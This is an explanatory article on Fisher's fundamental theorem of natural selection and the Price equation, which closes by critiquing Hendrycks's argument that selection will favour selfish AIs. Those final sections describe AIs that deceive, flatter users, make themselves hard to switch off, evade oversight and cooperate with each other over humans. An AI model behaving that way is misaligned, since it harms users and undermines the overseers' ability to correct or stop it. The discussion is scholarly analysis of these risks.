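# Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection and selection arguments about AI

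## Fisher's theorem and how it is derived

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection is a result in population genetics, the mathematical study of how the genetic make-up of populations changes. It relates how fast natural selection raises fitness to how much heritable variation in fitness a population has. The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published it in 1930 in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, where he wrote that an organism's fitness increases at a rate that "is equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time". Biologists have argued over this sentence ever since. Some writers on AI have recently taken up the theorem too. For example, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) starts from it to model AI systems that design their own successors.

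Fitness here means the rate at which an individual or a type leaves descendants. It does not mean being strong, clever or good for others, so a parasite that badly harms its hosts can be very fit.

Fisher compared his result to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed physical system never falls. He argued that both are statistical laws about large aggregates and that both require some measurable quantity to keep increasing. He thought his own law deserved "the supreme position among the biological sciences". He also recognized limits to the comparison, since species die out, and fitness is a different thing in every organism, whereas entropy has the same meaning for all physical systems.

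Fisher wanted a version of Darwin's principle in which the present condition of a species determines its rate of improvement. This would also answer the common complaint that natural selection relies on a long run of lucky accidents. Fisher replied that a casino owner has a steady income even though it comes from games of chance. He calculated how much chance would disturb the rate of increase from one generation to the next, and found the disturbance very small in any large population. Plutynski (2006), in *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, argues that the theorem is true provided its terms are used strictly as Fisher defined them.

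### The Price equation

Fisher's theorem is easiest to derive from the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, decades after Fisher stated the theorem.

Take a population made up of several types. Type $i$ forms a fraction $x_i$ of the population and has fitness $w_i$, the number of offspring each member leaves in the next generation. The mean fitness and the variance in fitness are

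$$\bar w = \sum_i x_i w_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w) = \sum_i x_i (w_i - \bar w)^2 .$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If all types are equally fit, it is zero.

Now pick any trait $z$ that one can measure, with value $z_i$ in type $i$. In the next generation, the fraction of the population that descends from type $i$ is $x_i w_i/\bar w$. These descendants may differ from their parents, by an average amount $\Delta z_i$. The new mean of the trait minus the old one is then

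$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i x_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}(z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i x_i z_i = \sum_i x_i\left(\frac{w_i}{\bar w} - 1\right) z_i + \sum_i x_i \frac{w_i}{\bar w}\,\Delta z_i .$$

Relative fitness $w_i/\bar w$ averages exactly 1, so the first sum on the right is a covariance. That gives the Price equation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\Delta z\right).$$

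The covariance is the selection term. It is positive for height if taller individuals leave more offspring. The second part, the transmission term, is the average difference between offspring and parents, weighted by the parents' fitness. It includes the effects of mutation and a more ordinary effect that Queller (2017) describes in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*. Exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional offspring, because their genes mix with those of ordinary mates and because offspring do not generally inherit the effects of their parents' surroundings.

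This derivation uses no biology. Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, calls the equation a mathematical tautology and points out that $z$ could just as well be the abundance of a chemical compound in a galaxy. Because it is so general, the equation gives the mean one step ahead but not the new covariance needed for the following step. Following a population over many generations therefore requires additional assumptions about how the population works.

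### When offspring copy their parents

Fitness is itself a trait, so one can put $z = w$. The covariance of relative fitness with fitness is the variance divided by the mean, and the equation becomes

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} + \text{transmission term}.$$

The transmission term is zero if offspring are exact copies of their parents and each type has the same fitness in the next generation as in this one. The second condition is needed because even an exact copy can have lower fitness than its parent if the environment has changed. When both conditions hold, the change in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall.

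Suppose two clonal types start in equal numbers, one with fitness 1.0 and the other with fitness 1.2. Mean fitness is 1.1. Each type's fitness differs from the mean by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01, and the formula predicts a rise in mean fitness of 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. Counting offspring directly gives the same answer. The fitter type goes from 50 per cent of the population to 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5 per cent, and the new mean is about 1.109.

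Mean fitness cannot keep rising for long. After ten generations the fitter type makes up 86 per cent of the population and the variance has fallen by half. After twenty-five it makes up 99 per cent, the variance is about 0.0004, and mean fitness has almost levelled off just below 1.2. If the fitter type had started out rare, the variance would have risen until the two types were equally common. Drossel (2001) explains in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* that selection acts on the genetic variation already present. Selection reduces that variation, and unless mutation or some other source adds more, the population stops at the fittest type it contained at the start.

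The units are easy to get wrong. In the example, fitness is a plain number of offspring per parent and the change is a change per generation. Fisher worked in continuous time. His measure of fitness, the Malthusian parameter $m$, is a growth rate, much like a rate of compound interest; for Australian women around 1911 he put it at 0.0123 per year. If type $i$ grows at rate $m_i$, its share changes at the rate $x_i(m_i - \bar m)$, and so

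$$\frac{d\bar m}{dt} = \sum_i x_i (m_i - \bar m)\, m_i = \mathrm{Var}(m),$$

with nothing to divide by. With rates measured per year, both sides are "per year, per year". Lee and Chow (2013), in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect*, note that the division by mean fitness comes in only when one counts in separate generations.

### What a sexual parent can pass on

Most animals and plants reproduce sexually and carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. If a gene has two variants, A and B, an individual can be AA or BB (a homozygote) or AB (a heterozygote). A clone inherits its parent's whole combination, but a sexual parent passes on only one copy of each gene and the mate supplies the other, as the textbook chapter *Properties of Single Loci* (2022) explains. A parent that succeeds because of a particular pairing therefore cannot pass on the pairing itself.

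In sexual populations, the full variance in fitness overestimates how fast selection raises mean fitness. Neher and Shraiman (2011), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits*, attribute this to the uncertain relation between parents and offspring, because of which selection can act only on the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance that a sum of separate gene effects can predict. Fisher called this part "the genetic variance", which has misled many readers.

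To calculate it, he introduced two quantities that are easy to confuse, the average excess and the average effect. The average excess of A over B is the difference in mean fitness between two groups. The first group contains all the AA individuals and half of the AB individuals, and the second contains all the BB individuals and the other half of the AB individuals. The average excess reflects how well carriers of A actually do, for whatever reason, including the influence of other genes that tend to accompany A. In Fisher's example of human height, tall people tend to marry tall people, so a gene for tallness usually occurs alongside other such genes. He estimated that its average excess is about a quarter larger than its average effect.

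The average effect is the contribution of the gene variant itself. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the number of copies of A (none, one or two), with each genotype weighted by its frequency. With many genes, the regression includes all of them at once, so that A's average effect excludes the effects of other variants that tend to occur with it.

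The slope depends on the population as well as on the gene, so it can change while the gene's chemistry stays the same. Australian Merino ewes average 1.48 lambs per litter with no copy of the Booroola variant, 2.17 with one copy, and 2.66 with two. Where the variant is rare, nearly all the sheep have no copy or one, and the slope under random mating is close to 0.69 lambs per copy. Where it is common, the slope is closer to 0.49.

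Fisher also described the average effect through an imaginary experiment, as the change in the population's average when one variant is turned into the other, as a mutation might do. Falconer (1985), in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'*, found that if the copies to change are picked at random, the result matches the regression slope only when mating is random or heterozygotes fall midway between the homozygotes. Lee and Chow think Falconer overlooked a condition in Fisher's wording. The substitutions have to respect the rules by which the population combines its genes, which in practice means holding fixed the ratio between the squared frequency of heterozygotes and the product of the two homozygote frequencies. The two definitions then agree as long as genotype and environment are independent. They read Fisher's two terms as distinguishing correlation (the excess)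 from causation (the effect).

### Fisher's own steps

Here $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies of A and B, $e$ is the average excess in fitness (Fisher's $a$), and $\alpha$ is the average effect. Falconer describes the response to selection in two stages, which make the proof easier to follow. Selection first changes gene frequencies in proportion to the excess, and that change then shifts mean fitness in proportion to the effect.

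For the first stage, copies of A grow faster than copies of B by exactly $e$, so the ratio $p/q$ grows exponentially at that rate. In symbols,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{q} = e, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad dp = pq\,e\,dt .$$

The frequencies change fastest when A and B are equally common, because $pq$ is then largest, and they change slowly when either is nearly gone.

For the second stage, recall that everyone carries two copies of the gene. Raising the frequency of A by $dp$ adds $2\,dp$ copies of A to the average individual, and each copy is worth $\alpha$. The gain in mean fitness from this gene is therefore $2\alpha\,dp$, or $2pq\,e\,\alpha\,dt$. Adding up over all genes,

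$$\sum 2\alpha\,dp = \sum 2pq\,e\,\alpha\,dt = W\,dt .$$

It remains to show that $W$ is the additive variance. An individual's predicted fitness $X$ is the population mean plus the sum of the average effects of its genes. The errors of a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the variance of $X$ equals the covariance of $X$ with actual fitness. The covariance between fitness and the number of copies of A is $2pq\,e$. Multiplying this by $\alpha$ and summing over the genes gives the covariance of $X$ with fitness, which is again $\sum 2pq\,e\,\alpha$. So $W$ is the variance of the predicted fitnesses and cannot be negative.

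Fisher's original text is harder to follow. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, describes one page of Fisher's definitions as "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". He also shows that the 1930 edition has $pq$ where it needs $2pq$. The 1958 edition corrects this slip, and the result holds despite the errors.

### Variance without any response

Suppose AA, AB and BB have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, both variants have a frequency of one half, and mating is random. Each copy of A adds 0.1 to fitness, so the additive variance equals the total variance, which is 2 × ¼ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Mean fitness rises from 1.1 to about 1.105 in one generation.

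Random mating produces a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB. If both homozygotes have a fitness of 1.0 and the heterozygote has 1.2, mean fitness is again 1.1 and every individual lies 0.1 from it, so the total genetic variance is 0.01. The two clones had the same mean and variance, and a clonal population with these values would rise to a mean of 1.109 in the next generation.

The sexual population's mean fitness does not change. The group with A and the group with B both have a mean fitness of 1.1, so the average excess is zero. The best-fitting line through the points 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 is flat, so the average effect and the additive variance are also zero. All of the 0.01 variance in fitness is dominance variance, which comes from how the two copies of a gene combine.

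Heterozygotes leave more offspring, so when each parent is weighted by its number of offspring, heterozygotes make up 54.5 per cent of the parents, and the parents' mean fitness is 1.109. But A and B are still equally common among the genes they pass on, so random mating produces offspring that are a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB, with a mean fitness of 1.1. In the Price equation, the selection term is +0.009 and the transmission term is −0.009, so mean fitness does not change from one generation to the next.

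Selection also keeps the population at this equilibrium. Memorial University's *Calculation of equilibrium allele frequency under heterozygote advantage* gives the general equilibrium frequency, which is one half whenever the two homozygotes are equally fit. If A rises to 60 per cent, its average excess becomes −0.04, and selection moves its frequency back towards equilibrium.

### Two results under one name

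Many authors call the clonal formula, the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, "Fisher's theorem". Harris does so for populations without mutation, and Frank remarks that the label is usual even though the formula is not what Fisher meant. A better name is the variance theorem. It uses all of the variance in fitness and gives the actual change in mean fitness if types copy themselves exactly and keep the same fitness. It can fail badly when organisms reproduce sexually, as the heterozygote example shows.

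Fisher's statement uses only the additive part of the variance. Queller derives it from the Price equation by following each individual's breeding value for fitness (the sum of the average effects of its genes) instead of fitness itself. When generations don't overlap, the result is the additive variance divided by mean fitness. This derivation requires him to set aside the transmission term, which he treats as close to zero or of secondary interest. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher limits the claim to the increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio", a restriction that most readers overlooked for forty years.

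## Why average fitness can fall: Price's and Ewens's readings

Readers who overlooked this restriction took Fisher's sentence to describe the whole change in mean fitness, which would mean that selection could only make a population fitter. This reading fitted a landscape that the American geneticist Sewall Wright described in 1932, in which each point stands for a possible genetic make-up of a population and its height stands for the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, though perhaps not the highest one. Wright thought Fisher's theorem supported this picture. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that Fisher vigorously rejected this reading of his theorem and in 1941 constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

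Mean fitness does rise and settle at a maximum in the narrow case where a single gene affects fitness, mating is random, types differ only in survival, and each genotype's fitness stays the same however common it is. But in a two-gene model that Moran published in 1964, mean fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak. Selection depends only on how well a variant's present carriers do. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of variants at different genes, just as it breaks up pairings at a single gene, so a variant that helped the parent may harm offspring who inherit it with different variants.

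When a type's fitness depends on how common the types are (frequency-dependent selection), a population can even settle stably at a minimum of average fitness, as Sacks showed in 1967. Because of such cases, many geneticists concluded that the theorem was false or held only under special conditions. As late as 2002, Crow wrote in *Here's to Fisher, additive genetic variance, and the fundamental theorem* that Fisher's statement is "not exact, and therefore not a theorem", although he thought it captured a great deal about evolution.

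### Price's two parts

Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had never meant the whole change. He wrote mean fitness $M$ as a sum over all variants of all genes,

$$M = \sum bQ ,$$

where $Q$ is a variant's frequency and $b$ is its average effect on fitness, adjusted by a constant so that the sum equals the mean. Nothing is missing from this sum, because the errors of the regression average out to zero. An instant later the frequencies are $Q'$ and the average effects are $b'$. Adding and subtracting $\sum bQ'$ splits the change in two:

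$$\sum b'Q' - \sum bQ = \sum b\,(Q'-Q) + \sum (b'-b)\,Q' .$$

The sum with $Q'-Q$ is the partial change, the amount mean fitness would change if the gene frequencies changed as they did but every average effect stayed the same. Price showed that the rate of this partial change equals the additive genetic variance. The sum with $b'-b$ is the rest of the change in mean fitness, which he called the effect of environmental change.

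Fisher used "environment" broadly, to include not only climate, crowding and other species but also dominance and the interactions between genes. For any one gene variant, the other genes in the population are part of the environment, so a shift in their frequencies also changes the environment. In Moran's model, then, the partial change is positive, but the change due to the environment is negative and larger, so average fitness falls. Price added that geneticists who had proved the theorem "under special conditions" had in most cases assumed conditions in which the average effects stay constant.

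Much of the confusion came from Fisher's writing. He had no symbol for the partial change, so he had to describe it in words. He occasionally described the increase as "produced by Natural Selection", but usually he omitted those words and expected readers to supply them. On Price's reading, selection always improves a species' ability "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". By then the conditions have changed, and Price judged that mean fitness is about as likely to fall under selection as to rise.

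### Fisher's balance equation

Fisher had a reason for caring so little about the total. If the mean growth rate of a species stayed well above zero, the species would overrun the earth, and if it stayed well below zero, the species would die out. Mean fitness in his sense therefore has to stay close to zero. He gave its total rate of change only in passing, in an equation that Price rearranged as

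$$\frac{dM}{dt} = W - D - \frac{M}{C} .$$

$W$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness, and $D$ is the rate at which a deteriorating environment lowers mean fitness. The last term represents crowding, and $C$ is a constant in units of time.

The crowding term depends on $M$ rather than on population size because it follows from an assumption called Gompertz density dependence, as Grafen (2020) explains in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. In a population of $n$ individuals, this means crowding lowers everyone's growth rate by $(\ln n)/C$, plus a constant. Since $\ln n$ increases at the rate $M$, the reduction increases at the rate $M/C$.

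If $W$ and $D$ stay constant, mean fitness settles at $M = C(W-D)$. With $W = 0.0010$ and $D = 0.0008$ (both per year per year) and $C = 10$ years, that value is 0.002 per year. The population then grows by 0.2 per cent a year while its mean fitness stays constant, even though the additive variance is always positive. Fisher said that the surplus of selection over deterioration shows up mainly as a steady increase in population size.

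### A population of cooperators

Mean fitness can also fall with no outside pressure, as in a population of cooperators and defectors that copy themselves exactly. Everyone has a base fitness of 1 and gains an amount equal to the share of cooperators in the population. Only cooperators provide this benefit, and they lose 0.2 by doing so. If half the population cooperates, cooperators have a fitness of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 and defectors have 1.5.

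Cooperators leave fewer offspring, so their share falls to 0.5 × 1.3/1.4, or about 46.4 per cent. Everyone now receives a smaller benefit.

| | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old shares, old fitnesses | 50% | 1.300 | 1.500 | 1.400 |
| New shares, old fitnesses | 46.4% | 1.300 | 1.500 | 1.407 |
| New shares, new fitnesses | 46.4% | 1.264 | 1.464 | 1.371 |

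The step from the top row to the middle row is the partial change, about +0.007, which equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean (0.01/1.4), as the theorem requires. The step from the middle row to the bottom row is the environment part, about −0.036. The two changes together lower mean fitness by about 0.029.

The same thing happens in every later generation. Each cooperator lost from the population removes a fitness penalty of 0.2 and a benefit of 1.0, so the environment part is five times as large as the partial change and has the opposite sign. By the time the cooperators have gone, the partial changes add up to +0.1 and the environment parts to −0.5, and mean fitness has dropped from 1.4 to 1.0. A population of only cooperators would have had a mean fitness of 1.8.

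### Ewens's proof

Price's paper had little effect on population genetics until Ewens (1989) adopted its interpretation of the theorem. In *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Ewens proved the theorem for fitness that depends on many genes.

For a single gene, the proof follows the two stages of Fisher's derivation, first from average excess to gene frequencies and then from gene frequencies to mean fitness. When generations do not overlap, the partial change equals the additive variance divided by mean fitness.

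The proof assumes a large population, fair inheritance (each of a parent's two copies has an equal chance of reaching an offspring) and no mutation. It holds for any pattern of mating and any amount of dominance or gene interaction. Ewens left a term out of his equation for the average effects when there are many genes, and his 1992 correction was still missing a term. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection in Ewens' sense* supplied the complete equation and confirmed that the theorem holds.

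Ewens concluded that Fisher's theorem was mathematically correct but had less biological value than Fisher claimed. He later proposed a modest use for it, since the partial change is the part of the total change in mean fitness that one can calculate without knowing the mating system. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Grafen, 2018) gives an example in which genotypes AA, AB and BB make up 20, 40 and 40 per cent of a population and have fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The partial change is 0.0114 whatever the mating system. The total change is a rise of 0.0074 if the organisms mate at random and 0.0220 if each fertilises itself.

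### Does the partial change measure selection?

Price found Fisher's theorem disappointing. He disliked that Fisher counted gene interactions as part of the environment, but he thought it a much more serious defect that the standard of fitness keeps changing, so that fitness always tends to increase yet stays near zero. He would have preferred a theorem about increase by a fixed standard. Still, he thought Fisher's result was probably the most anyone could correctly say about increasing fitness under general and realistic conditions.

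Grafen thinks the disappointment is misplaced, because Fisher wanted to isolate the effect of selection from the rest of evolution, and any measure that does this must omit something. His best argument uses the same three genotypes, but with equal fitness and with heights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. There is no selection, yet mean height falls by 0.004 under random mating and rises by 0.010 under self-fertilisation because the genes regroup. The additive part of the change is zero in both cases, so the partial change ignores this regrouping, as a measure of selection should.

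Grafen also excludes later changes in the fitness of each genotype, arguing that natural selection acts only on present differences. He points out that the total change in mean fitness can reveal little about selection. If a population's size is constant and fitness is measured relative to the average, mean fitness is 1 in every generation, however strong selection is. He regards the shifting standard as a plain fact of biology, since a different body becomes the well-designed one when a new pathogen arrives.

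Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, object that the partial change leaves out an important aspect of evolution. Birch sides with the sceptics for a more specific reason. Selection changes gene frequencies, and in many populations the average effects depend on those frequencies, so selection causes some of the change that Fisher attributes to the environment.

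The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch answers that "environment" must then include gene frequencies. Where average effects depend on those frequencies, selection cannot act without changing the environment, so a rule about selection in a constant environment never applies.

The example of the cooperators makes Birch's point hard to reject. Without selection, their share would have stayed at one half and mean fitness at 1.4, so selection is responsible for the whole fall of 0.029. Grafen's height example is equally sound, but it concerns changes that occur without selection, whereas selection caused the cooperators' loss. The partial change explains why defectors spread, but predicting how the population will fare requires the total change.

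Grafen's own 2020 paper qualifies the theorem with a model of a trait, such as body size, whose best value drifts steadily as the environment changes. The population evolves towards the optimum but lags behind it. The total rate of change in mean fitness contains Fisher's three terms and two more. Mutation lowers mean fitness by spreading the population out, and selection against extreme individuals on both sides raises it by narrowing the population. Fisher identified the effect of selection with the additive variance, which does not include this narrowing, so Grafen accepts that the identification "is not quite right". He restricts the theorem to directional selection, which pushes a trait one way.

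At the model's equilibrium, the lag behind the optimum is constant. The gain from additive variance then equals the loss from the moving optimum, the two extra terms cancel, and mean fitness stays at zero while selection continues indefinitely.

The dispute is still open. Lessard and Ewens replied to Grafen's defence, and Grafen says they remain unconvinced. Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, report that Ewens has since raised doubts about the mathematics of the single-gene case as well.

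### What selection maximises

Biologists who study behaviour often assume that selection maximises fitness, and population geneticists often deny it. Birch finds that they may mean different things. A claim about maximisation can be about the mean fitness of a population or the fitness of individuals. It can also be about where evolution stops or only the direction in which it moves.

For mean fitness, neither version holds in general. Moran's population stops away from a peak, and the mean fitness of the cooperators' population falls steadily. The claim about individuals holds up better. Once everyone defects, no individual in a large population could do better by cooperating, since it would give up 0.2 and get almost nothing back. Each does the best it can given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium), although all would be fitter if all cooperated.

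Even this claim has exceptions. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, but people with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. Selection keeps both this variant and the normal one in the population, so some people in every generation are born with less fit combinations. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares such a population to a streetcar at a temporary stop. A mutation may eventually provide the resistance without the disease, and the population then moves on to a stop where individuals behave optimally. That requires suitable mutations and an environment that stays stable for long enough, and theory alone cannot guarantee either. Birch therefore recommends looking for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, and then checking whether a given trait evolved under those conditions.

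### Measurements in wild populations

The additive variance in fitness is hard to measure because it requires lifetime breeding records and family trees for large numbers of wild animals. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, assembled such data on 249,430 birds and mammals from 19 populations, which field biologists had followed for 11 to 63 years. They measured fitness as the number of offspring an animal produced in its lifetime, including zero for the many that died young. Their statistical model used the family trees to estimate how much shared genes made relatives alike in breeding success, and it allowed for inbreeding and for differences between mothers and between years of birth.

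Bonnet and colleagues measured fitness relative to the population average, so the additive variance equals the proportional increase in mean fitness per generation that the theorem attributes to selection. This variance averaged 0.185 across populations, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.088 to 0.303, about twice the average of earlier estimates. The median was 0.10, and about half of the populations showed clear evidence of some additive variance. In a typical population, then, selection tended to raise mean fitness by about 10 per cent per generation.

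If nothing had opposed it, an increase of that size would have led to exponential population growth, but none of the 19 populations grew that way. Bonnet and colleagues infer that harmful mutations, immigrants' genes or worsening environments cancelled the gains, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

Shaw and colleagues separated some of these contributions by experiment in the partridge pea, an annual plant of the American prairies. They planted seeds of known families at three sites in Minnesota and Iowa in three successive years. They compared the same families across years to measure the effect of the environment. They also planted the offspring of the first two years' plants beside the following year's seeds, which gave six comparisons between parents and offspring.

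At one Minnesota site in 2016, the plants produced an average of 1.40 seeds for each seed planted. Weighting the families by how many seeds they left raised the average to 1.75, and this increase is the gain from selection. In 2017, a poor year, the same families averaged only 0.85, and the offspring of the 2016 plants averaged 0.94. Across the experiment, selection produced a genetic gain within the parents' generation in all six cases, clearly in five, though the gains were generally smaller than the theorem predicted. In three of the six, the offspring still had lower mean fitness than their parents. Many families that did well one year did badly the next, so the relative advantages that selection had acted on did not last either.

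## The argument that natural selection will favour selfish AIs

The Price equation doesn't refer to genes, so it also applies to software that people copy, modify and discard. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, draws on this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AIs meet the conditions for natural selection and that competition among companies and armies will make selection on them strong. Because selection tends to favour selfish traits, he concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, whatever their developers intended.

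"Selfish" here means tending to spread one's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no intentions, but it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. By the same standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person unemployed has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. The definition also covers the power loom, which replaced weavers. Hendrycks worries more about AIs because they may be able to plan, deceive and act without supervision.

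### Three conditions and the traits that spread

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for natural selection in 1970. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones (Hendrycks calls this retention), and different variants must spread at different rates. Hendrycks expects variation because companies, armies and private users will adapt AIs to their own purposes, and he doubts that a single system will suddenly surpass all the others. Retention occurs whenever developers build a new model from an old one, or train one from scratch using architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Variants spread at different rates because people adopt and imitate some systems more than others.

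Web browsers are an example of selection outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

The conditions are so easy to meet that Hendrycks lists musical genres, legal systems and car designs among the things that meet them, so the danger must come from the particular traits that spread among AIs. Being useful helps an AI to spread, but so does merely appearing useful. People who train AIs reward the answers they believe to be right, which can produce an AI that tells them what they expect to hear. An AI tied into so many daily operations that its owner would rather leave it running is also likelier to survive and leave copies than one that is simple to switch off. Loose constraints can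 be an advantage too, because an AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it.

Hendrycks thinks competition will stop cautious developers from keeping such traits out. A company that insists on human checks may lose to one that drops them. In a war, commanders might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their autonomous weapons if they thought defeat was certain without them. Even if some developers build unselfish AIs, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. He expects this to happen fast, because AIs could pass through many generations within one human lifetime.

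### Why selection would not protect humans

Natural selection has also produced a lot of helping behaviour. Vampire bats feed group members that found no blood that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives tending the queen's larvae. Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms behind such behaviour would lead AIs to cooperate with each other but not with people.

Through reciprocity, helping benefits the helper when the recipient is likely to return the favour, or when the helper gains a good reputation. Reciprocity protects humans only as long as they have something to offer AIs. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might have as little reason to cooperate with people.

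Kin selection follows a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

$$rb > c ,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient (both in offspring) and $r$ is their relatedness. Hendrycks gives the rule the wrong way round. He writes that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. His conclusion survives the slip. If the relatedness between an AI and a human is close to zero, hardly any benefit to the human can make up for even a small cost to the AI. Copies of one model, on the other hand, are as closely related as clones, so the same rule would favour AIs that help their own kind. Competition between groups would not help people either, because a group made up only of AIs would beat a mixed group once the humans in it added nothing.

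These arguments are about AIs that no longer need people. While humans still decide which systems get money and electricity and which are copied, an AI may best increase its fitness by serving people well, and reciprocity then works in humans' favour.

### What the equations contribute

According to Hendrycks, the Price equation formally justifies each of the three conditions. It does explain why each one matters, since the selection term is zero if either the trait or fitness does not vary, and without retention the transmission term cancels whatever selection has gained. But the equation holds for any population, so it does not determine whether the selection term for a given trait is positive or negative. Whether deceptive AIs leave more copies than honest ones depends on markets, laws and training methods. Hendrycks's premise that selection favours selfishness therefore has to rest on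 his examples and on the comparison with animals.

He cites Fisher's theorem once, to support the claim that "the rate of adaptation is directly proportional to the variation". Fisher meant only the additive variance in fitness, so a thousand AIs with different architectures and specialities add nothing to it if people copy them all equally often. When developers copy whole systems exactly, all the variance in fitness counts, as it does for clones. When they combine parts from several systems, a part that works well only with the other parts of its original system may add as little to the response to selection as the heterozygotes' advantage did.

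The theorem also gives only part of the rate at which average fitness changes. A population of AIs, like the population of cooperators, could therefore become less fit on average while selection worked exactly as Fisher described. The theorem also doesn't identify which traits make AIs fitter, because the variance in fitness is the same whether the fitter AIs are docile or deceptive.

Hendrycks also argues that a varied population of AIs will be more resilient, just as a farmer who plants several varieties is less likely to lose the whole field to one disease. Fisher's theorem does not address this kind of insurance against an uncertain future. The main argument hardly needs the citation to Fisher, though, because Lewontin's conditions require only some heritable variation in fitness, which AIs plainly have.

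### Redesign as biased inheritance

The appendix to Hendrycks's paper creates a bigger difficulty by restating the conditions more strictly. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, it requires that populations retain variation "without developmental bias". This excludes cases where offspring differ from their parents systematically in one direction. In terms of the Price equation, the transmission term for the trait should be close to zero. AI developers break this condition on purpose whenever they find a fault in one model and train the next model not to have it.

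Suppose that half of all AI systems flatter their users, and that flattering systems leave 1.2 successors each while candid ones leave 1.0. With perfect inheritance, the flatterers' share would rise from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation. Now suppose developers remove the flattery from one in ten of the flatterers' successors and leave the candid systems alone. The selection term is still +0.045, but the transmission term is −0.055, so the flatterers' share falls to 49.1 per cent. If developers do this every generation, the share eventually settles at 40 per cent. If they correct more than one in six, flattery eventually disappears, even though each flattering system still leaves more successors than a candid one.

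Redesign can also reinforce selection. A company that sees flattery bring in customers may build more of it into the next model. The strict conditions are sufficient but not necessary for evolution by natural selection, so selection can still operate where they fail. But Hendrycks concludes that, because AIs meet the conditions, only the intensity of selection remains in question. That doesn't follow if developers' corrections can outweigh selection, and the example suggests that fairly modest corrections could.

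### Cowen's request and the return of GPT-4o

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that such extreme conclusions called for a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, and he could not see why Hendrycks had relied on verbal argument.

Cowen named two assumptions that any such model should contain. The first is that people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. Few employers, for example, want a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to the results its employer wants. If AIs shirked completely under such contracts, people would stop investing in them, and their fitness would fall.

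Hendrycks's paper partly answers both points. An AI can please people without serving them, since appearing useful is often enough, and contracts bind an AI only while people control something it needs. Neither answer is a model, however, and Cowen's request for one was fair. Harris and others have since built such models.

Events in August 2025 bear on Cowen's assumption that people spread what pleases them. In ChatGPT, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found warm and companionable, with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 friendlier. Hendrycks had written in 2023 that people would become attached to charming AIs and be outraged by suggestions of destroying them.

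The protests show that a model's manner can affect how long it stays in service, and that a company may then build the same manner into another model. They do not show that GPT-4o tried to survive. One case also cannot establish that likeable models generally leave more successors, which would require comparing many models. OpenAI also kept the final decision. It withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered users too much, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite the earlier protests.

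### Are AIs more like dogs or wolves?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions but consider those conditions a very low bar. They take from Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook Darwinian case, offspring inherit only from their parents and differ from them by small, undirected changes. AI development is less Darwinian because developers copy features from rivals' systems, replace whole designs at once and have some idea in advance of what a change will do.

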